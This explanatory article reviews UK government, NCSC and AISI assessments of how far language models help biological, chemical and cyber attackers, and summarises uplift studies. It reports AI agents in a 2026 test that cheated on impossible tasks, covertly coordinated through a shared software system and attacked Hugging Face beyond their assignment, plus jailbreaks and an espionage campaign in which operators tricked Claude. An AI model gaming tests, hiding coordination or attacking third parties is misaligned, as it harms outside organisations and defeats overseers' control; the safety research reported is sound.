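# UK Government Assessments of AI Uplift for Biological, Chemical and Cyber Attacks

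## What the government judged in October 2023

Since October 2023 the British government has published assessments of whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make biological, chemical and cyber attacks easier to carry out. Some are forecasts by intelligence analysts, and others report tests of particular models. All are relevant to uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other tools, usually web search. When the AI Safety Institute (2024) first described its methods, it proposed to study what bad actors could do with advanced AI "compared to the use of existing tools such as internet search".

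A model's capability is different from uplift. The institute's researchers asked a set of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. Whether this gain in capability gives anyone uplift depends on the user. Someone who could already find the answers by searching gains little beyond some saved time, and a novice who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones may end up worse off. To cause actual harm, someone must also intend it, get past the model's safeguards (the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests), and then obtain the materials or find a way into the network. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the UK Government Office for Science similarly argued that risk comes from a model's capabilities together with how people use it, and that access and safety measures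 also affect the risk.

Three public bodies matter here. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (the "science department") led the government's work on AI until July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) states that the Prime Minister then divided its functions among other departments. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the cyber security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025, and moved to the Cabinet Office in the 2026 reorganisation. AISI has no power to stop a model's release, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that it would not act as a regulator or designate any system as safe.

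### A paper for Bletchley

The science department published the first assessment, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, on 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is now online as the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023). Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In autumn 2023 these were mainly the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Agents built on these models still got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks.

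It was a discussion paper, and the government stated that it did not represent policy. Eight outside experts commented on it, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, but the department said the text did not represent their views either. The paper reviewed published work and included footnotes that readers could follow up.

The UK government released two other documents with it, according to the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Annex A gave scenarios for AI in 2030. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* matters more for attacks. Generative AI is AI that creates new text, images or other content. Annex B drew on intelligence assessments as well as research and expert opinion, so it is presumably the better informed of the two texts on misuse,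 but it is harder to check because it has no footnotes.

### Biology and chemistry

The biology and chemistry part of the UK government's *Frontier AI* says that language models can tailor scientific explanations and laboratory instructions to the user. It cites a study in which models gave directions on how to acquire biological and chemical materials. According to the paper, the models of 2023 also had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and more when researchers connected them to web search and specialist software. A model connected to laboratory robots, or to a cloud lab (an automated laboratory that people operate remotely), could instruct the equipment directly.

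Biological design tools are specialised AI systems trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins, and RFdiffusion, which designs new ones. By 2023 these tools could generate novel proteins with a single simple function and could support the engineering of biological agents with combinations of desired properties. A frontier AI chatbot that can run such a tool on request makes it available to people who could not have run it themselves. Developers often release design tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

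However, the department judged that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work and that the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", although better models and more automation could soon lower some of the barriers. In Annex B, the UK government listed a few of these barriers: acquiring components, manufacturing equipment, and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and rarely write down. It added that these barriers had already been falling and that generative AI could speed this up.

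Each step in this chain is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. Six of the sixteen footnotes in this part cite the same report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which was then still forthcoming. It is the only source in five of them, including the notes on laboratory instructions, troubleshooting and the remaining barriers. Its publisher, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, says the report draws on more than 30 experts to summarise the risks. Their informed opinion is useful, but it cannot show that a novice with a chatbot gets further than a novice without one. The department also cited the report for its statement that experts disagree about how large a risk AI advances pose for biosecurity.

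The UK government conceded that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything over existing tools such as web search, since "studies do not yet control for this". This is the most important sentence in the part, but it is easy to miss at the end of a paragraph about future models. To control for web search, researchers would give one group a language model and a comparable group only a search engine, set both the same task, and compare results. If six in ten novices with a chatbot produced a workable plan, the uplift would be zero if six in ten with a search engine also did, and large if only one in ten did. The studies available in October 2023 measured, at best, the success rate with a chatbot.

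So the government had an argument for uplift in biology but no measurement of it. This seems at odds with the claim that opens the same chapter, that frontier AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. The two are consistent if the opening claim covers all kinds of misuse, including fraud and phishing, where a drop in the skill required was easier to see. The evidence did not support reading it as a finding about biological weapons.

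The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes a summary of the summit's 1 November session on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne. According to the summary, GPT-4 and its equivalents make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks, including the design of biological and chemical weapons. The summary does not repeat the caveat or mention web search.

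A first comparison of language models with web search existed by then. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that, in research done before the summit, the two gave users broadly the same level of information in many instances, though the models were sometimes faster. In some specific uses the models could also coach a user and troubleshoot, which "may give an uplift above web search". But they were frequently wrong, so they might equally make a novice less capable. The institute gave no figures, such as the number of participants or the size of the difference, and stressed that its summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluations. Its findings are a reasonable guess about where any uplift would come from, and AISI later ran its own uplift study.

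### Cyber attacks

The department was more definite about cyber risks. It expected frontier AI to make existing ones significantly worse, and it distinguished the effect on novices from the effect on skilled attackers.

The UK government judged that AI models gave novices limited uplift. A model could advise on attack techniques, criticise a plan or find information about a target, and users frequently got round its safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. But the models often gave made-up or unhelpful answers, which limited their use to novices. The government expected uplift to grow as the models improved.

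AI systems saved skilled attackers time. The department's example was malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, which once took experts a good deal of work and which AI systems had helped to create. It also cited the security company Check Point, which reported that users of underground forums claimed ChatGPT helped them rewrite malware in other programming languages. These are criminals' claims about their own productivity, so it seems reasonable to discount them somewhat.

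The case that AI could improve phishing was stronger. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or money, and AI systems could gather intelligence on a target, imitate the voice of a trusted contact and write persuasive messages to a particular person. Language models are good at producing fluent, tailored text, and most attackers already get into organisations by deceiving people rather than by breaking software. The claim that AI creates new attack techniques is the weakest. Its example, malware that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim, comes from a conference demonstration in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and isn't evidence about language models.

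Before the summit, the AI Safety Institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose specialists divided a cyber attack into tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. However, the scores relied on the specialists' judgement, and nobody measured how novices did without a model.

The department called the overall balance between attack and defence uncertain. It thought AI was highly likely to help defenders spot anomalies, scan for weaknesses and catch insider threats. But it also thought defence might lag behind attack in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws automatically might need much more capable models than existed in 2023.

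### What "unlikely" meant

Annex B put probabilities on some of these judgements, in words. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, that ties each term to a range, and the UK government printed it in full at the end of the annex:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
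| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps between the ranges are part of the yardstick. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts use words instead of figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a number such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The guidance also describes a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence for how sound the basis of a judgement is. Annex B has no such ratings, so readers cannot tell how well founded its judgements are. NCSC used the yardstick again in its own forecasts of 2024 and 2025.

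The best-known judgement in the annex is that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of 25% to 35%, so the judgement is less reassuring than it sounds in everyday English. In October 2023, the government was telling its readers that there was a substantial chance of fully automated hacking within about eighteen months, the period the annex mostly covered.

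The forecast is also hard to score because the annex does not define "fully automate computer hacking". The phrase could mean carrying out one complete attack on a weak network without human help, or replacing human hackers altogether. For 2023, 25% to 35% looks defensible on the first reading but far too high on the second.

The judgements about weapons are even vaguer. The government said generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks and "could" speed up the fall in other barriers, but neither term corresponds to a probability on the yardstick. The one firm probability it gave in this area was that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (95% or more) continue to impede the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. This is about as close as the 2023 documents come to a forecast on biological and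 chemical weapons.

### Two objections from the time

Several researchers thought the department was wrong to focus on frontier AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds objected that "frontier AI" leaves out the task-specific systems already on sale, and said most of the same risks apply to them. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham thought frontier models then posed less of a risk than models built for specific biological tasks, though she expected this to change as models began to combine literature, images and biological data. Wheeler, a co-author of the Nuclear Threat Initiative report, also said she was pleased with the government's framing.

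The department answered that it had limited its scope on purpose. It wrote that it would not cover powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, but it did discuss design tools as tools a frontier model could operate. This only partly answers Zucker's complaint. If Wheeler was right, the larger biological risk in 2023 came from tools that the government mentioned in one paragraph.

Mike Cook of King's College London objected to the emphasis, and mainly to the speech Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave on the day of publication. He argued that talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and human extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. The paper has a long chapter on such harms, including bias, job losses and the spread of false information, and the UK government acknowledged in the introduction that some experts consider some of the risks overstated. But the government also wrote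 there that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks", so an experiment in which a chatbot gave a would-be attacker no help would have had no obvious place in it.

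## The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC published its own forecast of how AI would help attackers three months after the Bletchley summit, and another in May 2025. Both deal only with cyber attacks, in more detail than the 2023 papers. Both cover fixed periods and attach a yardstick term to most judgements, so readers can now compare them with what happened.

### How NCSC makes an assessment

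NCSC Assessment, a team of analysts, writes these forecasts. The team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and consults experts in government, industry and allied countries, according to NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It then publishes a list of key judgements and a few pages of reasoning.

Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence because some of it is secret. When the second forecast came out, Tech Monitor quoted the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden as saying "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", but the government released only the conclusions, not the intelligence behind them. Neither forecast has footnotes, describes a particular attack or gives a confidence rating. When the NCSC wrote in 2025 that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research software flaws, it might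 have seen dozens of cases or inferred this from what the models could do. The government has clear reasons to protect intelligence sources, but readers can judge only whether the reasoning is consistent and whether the predictions came true.

### The January 2024 forecast

NCSC published its first forecast, covering the next two years, on 24 January 2024. NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving techniques that attackers already used. In a press release the same day, its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

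The most useful part of the forecast is a table of how much AI would help three groups of attackers with five activities:

| Activity | Novices: less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime groups | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching a target) | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
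| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools, meaning malware and exploits | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement (spreading through a network after getting in) | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

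NCSC's scale runs from minimal uplift through moderate uplift and uplift to significant uplift, so plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". Its ratings for reconnaissance, for example, mean that it expected novices to gain more than states. In "realistic possibility of uplift", the words "realistic possibility" are a yardstick term for a probability of 40% to 50%, not a grade on the scale.

NCSC did not define the grades or say what it measured uplift against, such as web search. The grades seem to compare each group with its own earlier ability, which would explain the words "from low base". A novice with significant uplift in phishing may still be much worse at it than a state that gained less.

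The reasoning behind the phishing grades is fairly convincing. Phishing emails often contain bad spelling, grammar or translation that makes them easy to spot, and a language model removes those mistakes. It can also write a plausible document to go with the email and keep up a conversation with the victim. Anyone could do this with a public chatbot. A state intelligence service presumably already had people who wrote the target's language well, so it had less to gain. Ransomware gangs, who lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, also commonly use phishing to get into networks, so NCSC thought AI was likely to add to the ransomware threat.

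NCSC judged that AI could generate malware capable of getting past current security filters, but only if someone trained the model on good examples of exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had large enough collections of exploits to do this. Most other attackers would lack the data, and many would also lack the money and expertise. NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely" before 2025.

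The text and the table do not fully agree. In the text, NCSC said any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement would probably go only to attackers who were already capable, but the table gives novices moderate uplift in tools, a higher grade than organised crime groups get. The best explanation is probably that novices would buy the tools. NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and the National Crime Agency reported that criminals had already begun to offer such services. The mismatch is smaller for the middle group. NCSC predicted "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration in the text, over a slightly shorter period, and plain "uplift" for both in the table. The grades seem best read as rough rankings.

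NCSC based the whole forecast on the assumption that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur in the two years. It defined this as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as one that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could change its view of malware and of exploits for flaws that have no fix yet. The assumption was reasonable, but it covered only a sudden jump. A series of ordinary model releases could also make the forecast out of date, without a clear point at which the assumption failed.

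### The May 2025 forecast

NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. It warns that "technical surprise is likely" (a probability of 55% to 75%) instead of repeating the assumption about transformative AI, and it has no uplift table.

The forecasts differ most on software flaws. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering and rated its help with malware and exploits as low. Sixteen months later it judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps attackers find flaws in code or configuration and write exploits for them.

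When a software company releases a fix for a flaw, attackers can learn about the flaw too, and they race to exploit it before everyone has installed the update. NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Even careful organisations are exposed to zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. With these flaws, NCSC expected AI to help skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own. If defences did not keep up, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

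NCSC also became more cautious about defence. In its annual review for 2024, which NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* summarises, it had said that AI would do more for defenders than for attackers. In May 2025 it gave only a remote chance (5% at most) that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It concluded that there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that did not. Both judgements can be true, because a bank may gain more from AI than its attackers do while a small supplier that installs updates months late faces faster attacks without a similar benefit.

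NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" up to 2027 and that skilled people would need to "remain in the loop". It expected these people to automate parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws or changing malware to avoid detection. The forecast about full automation is clearer than the one about automated hacking in Annex B, because "end-to-end" excludes attacks in which a person steps in partway through, but NCSC did not define "advanced".

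### An espionage campaign directed by people

The best-documented test came four months later, in mid-September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

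Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

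The campaign fits the 2025 forecast well. It was highly automated, but skilled people had to stay involved because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The techniques were not new. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools and built software to connect Claude to them.

The campaign fits the 2024 forecast less well. It fell within the forecast's two-year period. NCSC had predicted only minimal uplift in lateral movement, even for highly capable states, but an AI agent did most of the lateral movement in this campaign. Training data was also less of an obstacle than NCSC had thought, because the attackers could use a commercial model and free tools instead of training a model on a secret collection of malware. The forecast assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, and there was no obvious one in the period, so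 that assumption does not easily explain the error.

However, measuring uplift requires knowing what the group could have done without Claude, and this case doesn't show that. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same handful of organisations without it, using more staff and time. The case is good evidence that AI can replace much of the labour in an intrusion, but weaker evidence that it let this group do something it otherwise couldn't. The 80% to 90% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the company benefits from appearing to have a capable model and to be good at catching misuse.

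### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how it happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the incident on its premises for six days.

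OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because nobody could exploit the flaw, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a system for installing software, and some found they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

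The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had quickly worked out how to generate the hidden text, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents for much of the reading, though they called these agents often unreliable. Some of the investigated agents' communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said that, except where noted, nothing else important to the conclusions was removed. The broad account still seems solid, since the investigators had more than 70,000 of the investigated agents' messages and files.

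Whether this counts against the 2025 forecast depends on how one reads the forecast. Hundreds of agents sustained an attack for more than a day without a person choosing the target or approving the steps, which is close to what NCSC had called unlikely. But NCSC was writing about attackers who develop automated attacks to use against others, and OpenAI had not set out to attack anyone. The agents were also already working on hacking tasks with the computing resources of a leading AI company, a setup few criminals could copy.

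The second reading is closer to what NCSC wrote, so the incident does not strictly falsify the forecast. Even if it were the kind of event NCSC called "unlikely", such events should happen about three times in ten. But NCSC's reason, that skilled people would need to stay involved, looks out of date by July 2026. In both forecasts, NCSC also sorts attackers by skill and resources and assumes that a person or a state wants the attack to happen, so neither forecast covers agents that attack a company on their own initiative.

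### What happened to the number of attacks

Neither case is much evidence for or against the main forecast of 2024, that AI would increase the volume of attacks. One is a campaign against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. The other is a single incident that began in one company's experiment. Neither case covers attacks that used other models or that nobody detected.

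NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had made effective use of AI. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, including new criminal groups, wars and old software. The counts since then also show no consistent trend. NCSC handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024. According to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, it handled 429 in the following year, but the number it rated nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports 337 incidents that needed the centre's support in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant.

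If NCSC counted incidents the same way each year, its own test would suggest that attackers used AI heavily in 2025 and much less in 2026, which is hard to believe. The totals also include only incidents that reached the centre and needed its help, and they do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Constantin adds that most successful attacks in the latest year still used familiar methods, such as known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords and social engineering. This fits NCSC's forecast that AI would improve existing techniques, but it would also fit if attackers had used no AI.

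The NCSC has since extended its projections to 2028 in a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026. In its annual review that month, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" (80% to 90%) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It still expected attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). A week earlier, governments and companies had rushed out security updates because researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on.

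## What AISI's chemistry and biology tests found

The government's published evidence on chemistry and biology, which NCSC's forecasts don't cover, comes mainly from AISI. AISI first tested what models know, then studied what people can do with the models' help. It keeps its questions and the details of its riskiest tasks private, so outsiders can assess its general methods but can't repeat the tests.

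### The first results, in May 2024

In May 2024 AISI published results for five publicly available language models, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models answered more than 600 private questions written by experts in four areas: basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with robots or cloud labs. Some questions were written as if by a novice and contained a misconception the model had to notice. Others were written as if by a specialist trying to work faster.

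AISI compared the models' answers with those of human specialists on the same questions. The specialists had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and took up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the specialists. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. Purple beat the specialists at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology. Models sometimes made up functions when they wrote code for lab robots.

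The baseline came from few people. Only two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on chemistry or automation.

A language model graded the answers, and AISI checked its grades against those of human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.8 between human graders but only 0.52 between the model and the humans. They disagreed mostly about which answers were partly correct, and the model accepted an answer that humans had marked wrong less than 1% of the time. The finding that most models matched the experts is therefore fairly reliable, but the finding about Yellow is less so because it depends on the partial grades.

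These tests measured knowledge and involved no novices, so they could not show whether a model helped anyone more than web search did. AISI said it was developing longer scientific tasks and running randomised trials of uplift.

### Protocols, troubleshooting and images

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has results from both kinds of work and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. By then AISI had two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. Models first beat the experts' biology score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best one exceeded it by about 60%.

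That figure is relative to the experts' score, so the model scored about 61% (38% × 1.6), not 98%. AISI counted some "equivalent professionals" as experts, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory technique than a working biologist.

AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments. Two grading models scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant it lacked at least one essential component. To check the scores, AISI had selected protocols tried in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The laboratory check makes this finding much stronger evidence than a language model's grade alone, though a beginner may be unable to carry out a protocol that is feasible for someone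 with training.

Experiments often go wrong even with good instructions, so AISI wrote questions about common laboratory problems. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model it tested did. The best model scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than the baseline of 44%.

Other questions included images, such as a photograph of bacterial colonies or an instrument reading, and imitated how a novice would ask for help. Until 2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant lab. In mid-2025, models outperformed the experts for the first time. The ability to answer questions with images matters because beginners often can't describe a problem in words well enough to get help.

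Models did worse when they had to design a whole plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Designing one on a computer means finding the right sequences and assembling them correctly. With access to the web and specialist software, models could find sequences from high-level instructions, but they struggled to finish a design, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still suggested that AI might cut this work from weeks to days. That could be true for someone who can spot and fix the mistakes, which a novice probably couldn't do.

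### The protocol-writing study

The report's most direct measure of uplift is a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for producing a virus in the laboratory. One group used frontier models and the other used only the internet, a comparison that was missing in 2023. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

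Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as people being almost five times more likely to succeed, but 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol. Their odds were then 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which correspond to a probability of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%, and that is 2.7 times as high as 20%.

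AISI gave the odds ratio without the success rate of either group, so the true increase could be quite different. The table applies its result to three assumed rates:

| Assumed success with internet alone | Success with a model | Range from the confidence interval | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 times |

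These cases would mean different things for security, because most people with a model still fail in the first case, while half the people in the last case could have succeeded without one.

An independent study by the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others also found a large benefit on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

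The two studies are strong evidence that language models add something to web search, at least for work on paper. The advantage may not extend to laboratory work, since a protocol does not teach anyone to keep cells alive or notice contamination.

### From paper to the laboratory

In the same report, AISI wrote that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI did not report the number of participants or a comparison with people who lacked a model, so the first finding shows only that novices with a model can succeed.

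The second statement doesn't show that the model caused the success. More determined people may ask more questions and also work harder in the lab. Someone whose experiment is going well also has more steps to ask about, while someone who gives up early stops asking. AISI said it hoped to release more of these results.

The best public evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier wet-lab work was mostly small or brief. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no wet-lab experience attempted a task with bacteria, using either a reasoning model or the internet alone.

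For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. The five tasks imitated the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

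Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. No individual task showed a significant difference in the full group either. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that screen for harmful content, so classifier refusals can't explain the result.

With so few successes, though, the null result is weak evidence against a small or moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw, they estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

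The result is better evidence against a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as in AISI's protocol study, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, or 19 of the 77 people, but only four succeeded. The studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the advantage in writing protocols did not carry over to completing the laboratory work.

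Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, which requires keeping human cells alive and uncontaminated, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

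Records of participants' activity help explain why this trial's results differed from those of AISI's tests. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA assembly task, which fits AISI's finding about plasmids. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. And 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded an image, so they didn't benefit from the models' ability to interpret photographs.

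Results from the cell culture task give little support to AISI's remark about heavier users. People who used the models more had somewhat higher odds of success, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish a real benefit from none (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This doesn't contradict AISI, whose tasks and participants may have differed.

The result surprised many specialists. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors noted that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The author argues that such trials may understate what models can do in practice, because users take time to learn how to use them and other developers later build tools around them. But Active Site supplied the laboratory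 and materials and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out barriers that a real attacker would face.

The trial's results are also specific to mid-2025. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial ran, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. METR's essay proposes a trial of this kind every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

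### Safeguards

How much help a commercial model gives its users also depends on its safeguards. In May 2024 AISI found that basic attacks defeated the safeguards of all four models whose results it reported. Some companies then added more layers of protection, especially against biological misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to get round the safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

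AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Protection varied widely between companies and was often much weaker for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't restore them. AISI also cautioned that whether a model answers a request doesn't directly measure the danger, since the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

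### Rebuilding tools and filtering data

On 26 October 2026 AISI announced two studies of other ways to restrict dangerous capabilities. Both concern specialised biological tools, which the government had largely left aside in 2023.

One way is to publish a paper about a tool but keep the code private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a tool from such a paper. The three tools tested were a commercial tool that designs molecules; ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences for a given shape; and RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures. The agents had no internet access. Each received the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the full paper or only its abstract.

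All four agents matched the commercial tool on the one measure the researchers scored, the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. Given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of ProteinMPNN's score. It could focus on the scored measure while ProteinMPNN's developers had other aims, so the higher score doesn't mean it built a better tool. Attempts cost an average of about $13 for the commercial tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

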